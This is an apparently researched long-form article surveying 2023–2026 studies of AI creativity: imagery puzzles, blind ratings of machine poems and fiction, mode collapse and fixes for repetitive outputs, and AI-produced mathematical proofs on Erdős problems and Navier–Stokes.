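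The human score is an average for people recruited online, not for architects or others who work with shapes every day. People answered "I don't know" or something similar 54 times, and the models never did. That difference could matter in real tasks, where a confident wrong answer can do more harm than admitting ignorance.

This task tests imagination much more than creativity, because the experimenters choose the parts and say how to combine them. The test-taker only has to keep track of a shape they cannot see and recognise it. The result is still a clear counterexample to the common belief that computers cannot imagine, if "imagine" means working out what an unreal situation would be like.

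### Why Stable Diffusion came last in Barcelona

A 2026 study of pictures in *Advanced Science*, by Silvia Rondini and colleagues at the University of Barcelona, seems to point the other way. They compared pictures by 27 visual artists, 26 non-artists, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released in 2022. Stable Diffusion worked from ideas supplied by people in one condition and without any human idea in the other. When 255 people rated the pictures for creativity, the artists came first, followed by the non-artists, Stable Diffusion with human ideas, and Stable Diffusion without them.

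The two studies tested different abilities. In McCarty and Morales's study, the instructions determined an object, and the task was to name it. In the Barcelona study, the person or model had to decide what to show, and success depended on whether other people found the result creative. A person could easily be good at one task and bad at the other, since someone who solves the umbrella puzzle at once may have no idea what to draw on a blank sheet.

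The models also differ in kind. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can write pages of notes about a problem before they answer, and GPT-5's results show how much this helps. Stable Diffusion has no stage for considering several ideas and picking one, so it has little to work with when the written description contains no idea. Unsurprisingly, human ideas improved its pictures, and the pictures made with them don't show what it can do unaided.

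Stable Diffusion also belongs to an earlier generation of systems than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in 2025. The Barcelona result supports the performance claim for that image generator. A better test of what machines could do in 2026 would let a recent language model think of an idea, write the description, look at the picture and ask for changes.

McCarty and Morales tried part of this. They told o3 to make a picture with an image generator after each step and use it to work out the answer. Its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Image generators often make mistakes when combining parts exactly as described, and a wrong picture may have misled the model. A system can therefore work out the right shape in words and still draw it badly, so both studies could be right. Newer image generators may make fewer such mistakes.

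### What the results leave open about inner experience

Neither study shows whether a machine has anything like a picture in its mind. McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success. A model might reason entirely in something like language, about edges, angles and positions. It might reason that way but also use knowledge it gained from images during training. Or it might build and manipulate something like an internal picture. They favour an explanation based on language, partly because more written reasoning helped and generated pictures did not. They also mention that tracking where things are may be a different ability from picturing what they look like, since some people with brain injuries have lost conscious mental images but can still reason about space.

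A model's success on these puzzles doesn't show that it sees mental images, because a person may be able to solve them without any. McCarty and Morales asked all 100 participants how vivid their mental images were. One person gave the lowest possible answer throughout, reporting no images at all, and still had the fifth-highest score. Across the group, people who reported more vivid images did no better than the rest.

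The Barcelona ratings don't help answer this either, because the raters judged only the finished pictures. An artist might have pictured her drawing vividly before she started, or worked it out as she went along, and the raters would have seen the same drawing. Stable Diffusion's ratings were low, but neither low nor high ratings would be evidence about whether it has inner experience.

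## Can models write fiction and poetry that readers judge as good as people's?

Researchers test this by asking readers to rate or compare stories and poems by people and models, without telling them which is which. The results depend heavily on who the readers are.

### Lay readers and poems

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test with ordinary readers. They collected fifty poems by ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and had ChatGPT-3.5 write fifty more in the same poets' styles. Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?* reports that 1,634 people tried to tell which poems were human. They were more likely to think a poem was human if ChatGPT had written it, and the five poems they thought least likely to be human were all by real poets. Another 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who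 were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher than the poets'.

Porter and Machery attributed these results to the machine's poems being easier to understand. In their view, readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for the incoherence they expected from a machine. Readers also expected to prefer human poetry, so when they liked a poem they guessed that a person had written it. Davis (2024) notes in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that about 90% of the people in the guessing test read poetry a few times a year or less. Those with more experience of poetry, however, were no better at guessing.

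Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the machine's poems and found almost nothing original in any of them. Most had a regular beat and four-line verses that rhymed AABB or ABAB. A simple rule based on these forms correctly sorts about 88% of the hundred poems into human and machine. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which makes it look more accurate than it is, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. Some of the machine's poems copied existing work. One Chaucer imitation was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one Dickinson imitation began with a whole verse of hers.

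Davis agrees that the machine's poems won because they were easy, and says it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. He thinks popular poets such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better against the machine. Lay readers also preferred easy verse before computers could write it. In an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, students who didn't know the authors praised a sentimental ballad and disliked a sonnet by John Donne. Porter and Machery's result is good evidence that an early chatbot could please people who seldom read poetry, but weak evidence that it wrote good poems.

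### Expert readers in 2023

Professional writers were much harder to please. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues took 12 stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words from *The New Yorker* and summarised each plot in one sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. Ten experts, including writers, literary agents and teachers of creative writing, read the stories without knowing who wrote them and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the ending felt earned.

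The published stories passed 84.7% of these tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The gap was widest on whether a story had a meaning beneath the surface, a test the published stories passed 88.9% of the time and the best model's stories passed 11.1% of the time.

This supports the performance claim for the models of 2023, at least against very good human writers. *The New Yorker* is highly selective, and the researchers had no amateur stories for comparison. The models' first drafts were too short, so the researchers had them expand the stories repeatedly until they were about as long as the human ones, which may have added padding. Still, the models wrote stories, which Fletcher had said in 2021 no computer could do.

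### What changed when a model trained on one author

Experts reached a different verdict in a later experiment, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Models and people wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The 28 people came from leading American creative-writing programmes, and most were studying for a Master of Fine Arts. Both groups got the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

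In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from those instructions alone. In the other, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and gave GPT-4o further training on each author separately. They left the original passages the test was based on out of the training data.

Readers then saw a human passage and a machine passage side by side, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

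| Readers and type of model | Chose the model's passage as better written | Chose the model's passage as closer in style |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, instructions only | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 29% (0.16) |
| General readers, instructions only | 57% (1.82) | 51% (1.06) |
| Experts, trained on the author | 58% (1.87) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, trained on the author | 70% (5.42) | 80% (16.65) |

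The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than the percentages do. Each ratio is the odds of readers choosing the machine's passage divided by the odds of their choosing the person's. If readers chose the machine's passage 58% of the time, its odds are 58/42, or 1.38, and the person's are 42/58, or 0.72, so the ratio is about 1.9. The percentages for models that had only instructions come from reversing this calculation on the published odds ratios.

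Training on one author raised the share of expert votes for the machine's prose from about a quarter to 58%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%, so the experts' preference may have been very slight. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report 62% for the same experiment because they count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair instead of individual votes.

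The change came partly because the trained models wrote fewer clichés. A program for detecting AI writing recognised 97% of the passages from models that were only given instructions, but 3% of those from trained models. Before the extra training, experts were less likely to choose passages that the program rated as more machine-like. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of that effect.

The experiment shows that experts don't always prefer human prose when they can't see who wrote it. But the instructions specified what happened in each passage, so neither the models nor the human writers had to invent a plot. The trained models had also processed nearly everything published by the author they imitated, while the instructions gave the human writers only 20 excerpts. The human writers were also imitating someone else rather than using their own voices. The researchers kept the authors' own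 passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised them, so a model that imitates Han Kang better than a student does is not necessarily as good as Han Kang. In Boden's terms, the models explored styles that people had already invented.

### Newer tests and longer works

In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the machine passages. The readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical, and 54% is close to an even split.

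Two papers from June 2026 are less favourable about what models write unaided. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing assistant, lists writers' complaints about repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. It adds that newer models seem to write better. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that earlier research found machine literature "both shallow and narrow", partly because the stories repeat one another's plot elements. Much of the research they summarise used models from 2023 to 2025.

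The longest stories in any of these blind comparisons had about 2,400 words. A novelist also has to make early scenes matter hundreds of pages later. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models could not yet do this unaided over many thousands of words, but expected that models would learn to. They also noted that books written with AI have become popular among self-published titles on Amazon's Kindle. A fantasy novelist recently published a book that accidentally included a prompt asking the model to imitate another writer. Some readers will buy such books, but we can't tell from sales how much of the writing a person did or how the books would fare in a blind test.

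### Does the author's name change the rating?

Porter and Machery told some readers that a machine had written the poems and others that a person had. The first group gave the poems lower ratings on 13 of 14 qualities, whoever the real author was.

In short fiction the effect may be much smaller. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. Each of 254 American readers saw one story, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The difference between the two names was about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and the labels together accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a slight penalty for AI. A simple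 prejudice against machines would not explain why the stories without an author line were rated lowest.

The names had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. The typical estimate of the writing time was 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more. Readers with a low opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but those with a high opinion were not, so an average for all readers can miss a penalty among some of them.

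Readers in all three groups saw the same two stories, so a penalty for Claude's name would not be a judgement of the writing. It could still reflect a sensible preference about authorship. Someone may want a poem about grief to come from a person who has grieved, just as she may value a friend's clumsy letter more than an elegant printed card. That preference bears on ontological creativity more than on the quality of the product.

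Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts in the style experiment after telling them that they had preferred machine-written passages. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some came to think that the purpose of writing lies in its process and intention rather than in the quality of the prose. The experiment didn't test whether they would have made the same choices if the passages had been labelled.

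### Can models judge writing?

A writer has to recognise which drafts are worth keeping, and the models of 2023 did badly at this. In *Art or Artifice?*, models applied the 14 tests, and no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a collection of creativity tests for models, used a model as a judge on some of the same tests. The experts had agreed reasonably well on only six of the 14, and *CreativityPrism* kept only those of the six on which the model also passed a check against human judges.

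In a July 2026 study led from the University of Cambridge, *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. As a group, the models rated 17 of them as important. They gave the most weight to novelty and little to social context, such as whether an idea was fashionable or came from a well-known brand.

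The researchers then had the models and three trained people rate 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The correlation between the models' average ratings and the people's was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another experiment, with 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, adding a sentence of context, such as one about the product's brand, raised people's creativity ratings but hardly changed the models'.

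Using fewer standards doesn't always make a judge worse. For example, an editor reading unsolicited manuscripts might welcome an assistant that ignored famous names. The study also didn't test fiction, and most of its models were small, inexpensive versions released in 2025, so stronger models may judge differently.

Even a mediocre judge can help a model that writes many drafts. If the quality of ten drafts follows a bell curve, a perfect judge would on average pick one about 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical draft. A judge whose ratings correlated 0.5 with true quality would get about half that improvement. Researchers still need to test whether models can judge their own fiction that well.

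### Ted Chiang's argument about choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2024 that art results from a great many choices. A writer makes one with almost every word. Someone who types a 100-word prompt and gets back a 10,000-word story has made about one in a hundred of the choices the story needed, and the model has to fill in the rest. It can roughly average other writers' choices, which makes the story bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative.

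The experts' complaints about clichés fit this argument well, but the experiment with trained models fits it only in part. The passages were derivative by design, and the instructions were much longer and more detailed than an ordinary prompt. But the models still had to choose the words and rhythms, and the experts slightly preferred the results to those of human writers. Leaving choices to a machine doesn't necessarily make them bad. Chiang might answer that a model doesn't really choose, because it has nothing it wants to communicate. That would be a reason to deny it ontological creativity, but it wouldn't make the prose worse.

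Chiang's argument also leaves room for authors who work closely with a model. A novelist might ask for thirty versions of a paragraph, keep two sentences, rewrite both, and work this way through the whole book. She would make thousands of choices, perhaps more than she would have made alone. Chiang accepts that people can make art like this, and mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition.

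When the Japanese novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, she said that about 5% of her book came word for word from ChatGPT. Her prize is good evidence that a serious novelist can use a model, but little evidence about whether ChatGPT could have written a prize-winning novel on its own.

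## Why do models' ideas resemble one another, and can that be repaired?

A reader can't tell from one story whether the model would write almost the same story for the next person. Ideas can be similar across one model's repeated answers, across different models' answers, and across the work of people who use them. Each kind of similarity needs its own evidence, because a fix for one may not help with the others. For example, a model that never repeated itself could still produce the same ideas as other models.

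### Repetition within one model and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times apiece. The requests were based on those of real chatbot users. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the most similar. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

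Different models resembled each other nearly as much, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also used some identical phrases to advertise phone cases.

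These similarities are far higher than those between answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison uses too low a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than pairs expressing different ideas, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

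The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had another model sort the 750 answers by content. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, and the rest covered many other ideas. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but four fifths of the answers still used the same metaphor. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, but across all 12, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so the newer models' answers were still repetitive.

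Neither study compared the models with people, who have also called time a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. In a study described in PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, researchers gave three verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, whom they had screened to keep out bots. The models' answers were more alike than the people's. This is better evidence of sameness between models, though only on short tests.

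### What happens when people work with a model

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, which gave each writer a good reason to use the model, but those stories were also more alike.

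Any partner might help a person come up with ideas, so researchers at Penn State University compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. The partners took turns at the Alternative Uses Task and at a storytelling task. Two of the researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, described the results in *Q&A*, an interview published by the university (McAuliffe, 2026). The people with AI produced about 12 uses per object, and the human pairs about 10. The chatbot's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words instead of 3. The people with AI seemed more original only until the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers. The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, and this gap grew as they went on.

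Human pairs had a built-in advantage because they brought 136 different people to the task, while the other group consisted of 72 people and 72 copies of one chatbot. But Beaty said that people's own ideas, excluding their partner's, were also more varied when the partner was human. Lai suggested that people may have been less engaged when they worked with AI. The interview supports a difference in favour of human pairs, but it gives no standardised effect size for variety and does not name the model, so it cannot establish how large the difference is or whether it applies to the newest models.

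In an earlier experiment with 202 university students in Germany, human pairs also did better than people using ChatGPT, according to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*. But *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that mixed groups of people and AI performed best while keeping a high diversity of ideas. Working with a model therefore doesn't always narrow a group's ideas, and the effect probably depends heavily on the task and how the work is divided.

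### How training narrows the answers

A language model starts as a base model, which its developers have trained only to predict text. They then usually train it to imitate example answers, and after that to produce answers that people prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the sameness to the people who supply the preferences. Their explanation runs as follows:

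1. People like text that is familiar and easy to process, so when two answers are equally good, raters tend to favour the more typical one.
2. Developers train a program called a reward model to predict the ratings, and it learns to give typical answers a bonus.
3. Preference training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with a high reward.
4. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes, the bonus breaks the tie, and probability gathers on the most typical answers.

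The result is mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y to a request x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and ε is noise. The base model's probability for the answer, π_ref, measures how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the raters' bias.

Preference training usually aims for the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Putting in the formula for r gives:

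π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the base model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by 0.16 shows that the trained model produces the most typical joke 78% of the time and the others 17% and 5%. Without the raters' bias, γ would be 1 and the original percentages would not change.

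To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. In each pair, raters tended to find the answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be good judgement rather than bias.

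Reward models can also make the problem worse. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers highest, training can steer the language model away from the others.

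Training on example answers, which comes before preference training, also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages of training in Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The base model scored 45.4%. Training on example answers cut the score by more than half, to 20.8%, and preference training then cut it to 10.8%. Some of that loss may be harmless, because poems that stray off the subject also raise a base model's score.

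### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also proposed verbalized sampling, a repair that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A model with mode collapse tends to give the most typical response to any prompt, so it answers a request for one joke with a very common one. When the request is for several jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set.

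When the researchers asked for one US state at a time, the answers were mostly a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the average probability for each state was close to how often its name appeared in a large collection of training text. In another test, ordinary requests for a story starting "Without a goodbye" produced three stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished, each mentioning her cold side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

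In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method raised the measured variety of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The basic version lowered quality, though less in larger models. Two more elaborate versions raised quality in larger models. One asked the model to reason first, and the other asked for further sets of answers in the same conversation. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, and models have a poor record of judging creative writing.

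People did rate the variety. They compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the right answers within its first 100 when asked only to list them all, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them. A user who just asks for a long list may get most of the benefit.

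Other experiments show that a model can describe variety it does not produce. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared two ways of eliciting a model's preferences among travel destinations. In 300 separate requests for one destination, the choices were concentrated on a few places at both a low and an ordinary temperature, but a single request for probabilities gave a wide spread. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) likewise concludes that the knowledge is intact and that models fail when they have to give one answer at a time.

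Just rewording a request has a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. Among the answers that expressed a recognisable idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the apparent variety may have been in the wording.

### Training for variety

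Most users will never learn these techniques, so developers would do better to build variety in. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this:

- Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) selects training examples so that rare answers survive if they are good.
- Creative Preference Optimization (CRPO) rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.
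- Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid outputs.

A model rewarded only for novelty could score well by producing nonsense, so DivPO and CRPO also take quality into account. Their success depends on whether the quality measure gives high scores to good ideas that are unusual. If it shares the raters' bias towards typical text, it will score some of those ideas too low.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) describes another approach, training models so that their separate answers follow the probabilities they state. The paper's tests include a biased coin that should land on heads only 0.5% of the time. Matching stated probabilities would reduce repetition but would not supply ideas the model doesn't list.

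### Why spread matters for the best idea

Suppose that people's ideas score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and a model's score 55 with a standard deviation of 4. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the pattern in some of the studies that compared people and models, where human scores ranged more widely. If the scores follow bell curves, a single idea from the model beats a single human idea about 68% of the time. The result changes when someone can choose from several. The best of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is expected to be about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, which gives 50 + 10 × 2.51 for people and 55 + 4 × 2.51 for the model:

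| Number of ideas from each side | People's best | Model's best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 65.0 |

With three ideas each, the two sides are about level, and after that people lead by more and more.

The model may be able to produce far more ideas than people can. With a million ideas, its best would be expected to score 74.5, still just below the best of 100 human ideas. It would need a little over two million to match them. Increasing the spread of its scores would help much more than producing more ideas. If the standard deviation rose to 6 and the average fell to 53, the best of a million would be expected to score about 82, which would more than make up for the modest loss of average quality.

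These figures assume that the ideas are independent, which mode collapse makes unlikely. If the original model's million answers contained only 1,000 different ideas, we would expect the best to score 68. People's ideas are not fully independent either, especially if everyone has consulted the same chatbot. The figure for a million also assumes that scores still follow the bell curve almost five standard deviations from the average, where real scores may behave quite differently.

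The calculation also assumes that somebody can find the best idea. If a judge's ratings correlate only 0.5 with true quality, each side gains half as much from picking its top-rated idea. With 100 ideas each, people still lead the model by 62.5 to 60.0, but a model with a million ideas reaches 64.7 and overtakes them. If experts could judge the 100 human ideas perfectly while a program sorted the model's million with a correlation of 0.5, people would win by 75.1 to 64.7. Generating huge numbers of ideas is therefore most useful where a verifier can test every attempt, as in the search for card collections without a set.

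### Is sameness built into the technology?

Repetition within one model seems to come mostly from training. The Tulu base model's poems were about four times as varied as those of the version after preference training, and users can recover much of the lost variety by changing the request. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be too varied, and that training on example answers moved them towards the right amount of variety from either direction, depending on the model and the data. So predicting text doesn't inherently force a model to repeat itself. But collecting more preferences from raters with the same bias won't help, because a larger sample would only give a more precise measure of the bias.

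Resemblance between models may be harder to remove. Jiang and colleagues did not establish its cause, but suggested that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote. Verbalized sampling aims to restore the variety of the base model, but if two companies' base models learned from much the same text, using it on both would make each less repetitive and still leave them with much the same ideas. Beaty made the related point that people draw on their own peculiar experiences. A user who has unusual material, such as a grandmother's letters or a laboratory's failed experiments, can give a model some of that experience by supplying it.

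Developers may also choose to keep some of the sameness. Someone who asks for a birthday message usually wants a reliably pleasant one and will never see the many similar messages that other people received.

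## Have AI systems made discoveries that needed a new idea?

A discovery requires only one good answer, so a model that writes much the same story for everyone may still solve a problem that no one else has solved. Mathematics is the best place to look for such discoveries, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. FunSearch's collection of 512 cards was an early example. Most open problems require a general argument rather than a single object like that collection, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce such arguments too.

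### What a checked proof establishes

Many of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. A model may produce thousands of faulty arguments, but Lean rejects any argument with a gap. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, judge whether the result matters.

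A proof can also be correct but not new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of those papers.

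### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Announcements of solved problems don't show how often a model fails. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes a test that the research organisation Epoch AI designed to avoid these faults. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open conjectures on his site, including only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no internet access or human help. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

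A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, bringing the total solved to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts.

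The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep result missing from Lean's library.

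By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from one source or another, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release earlier that month, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many of the manuscripts have proofs checked in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so 722 is not the number of confirmed discoveries. The release also can't be compared directly with Astra's score, because OpenAI was not working within Epoch AI's budget.

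### How one of the solutions works

One of the conjectures Astra settled, number 74 on Bloom's list, is about graphs, which are dots joined by lines. The aim is to colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Two colours are enough unless the graph contains a loop with an odd number of dots. In a loop of five, for example, alternating red and blue leaves two red dots next to each other.

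Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite graphs in which every finite part can be made two-colourable by removing a few lines. The number of lines to remove may grow with the size of the part, but only very slowly. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

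Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that describes the test, outline the argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Remove a few lines so that the shortest odd loops disappear.
2. Remove a few more to get rid of longer odd loops, and continue until none are left.
3. Colour what remains with two colours.
4. Put the lines back one batch at a time, in reverse order, and use the third colour to repair any clashes.

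In the loop of five, removing the line between the two red dots leaves a chain that needs only two colours. Putting the line back makes the two red dots clash again, and turning one of them green, the third colour, fixes this. In a large graph, the hard part is stopping the green dots from clashing with each other. Astra's proof does this by controlling where green can appear at every stage.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary. Astra solved this problem in all six attempts, and on a first look the six solutions contain three different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom don't say whether any of these needed a major new idea. They warn that a small change to a known method, overlooked by everyone until then, can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. The proof stays within ordinary graph theory, so it is an example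 of exploratory creativity.

Mathematicians have judged other results differently. Scientific American reports that the key step in another of Astra's proofs combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine credited the proof to patient assembly of puzzle pieces, not a profound intellectual leap. But joining ideas that nobody had joined before is combinational creativity, and people get credit for that too. The disproof of the conjecture about distances received stronger praise. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who spoke of "ingenious ideas", and his colleague Jacob Tsimerman said he had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed.

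### Finishing what other people started

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always continues to, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite. OpenAI's system showed that the speed can become infinite in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which Clay's rules allow.

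According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had an unreleased model work on all six unsolved Clay problems after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. But the general approach came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the method of using a force to drive a fluid towards breakdown.

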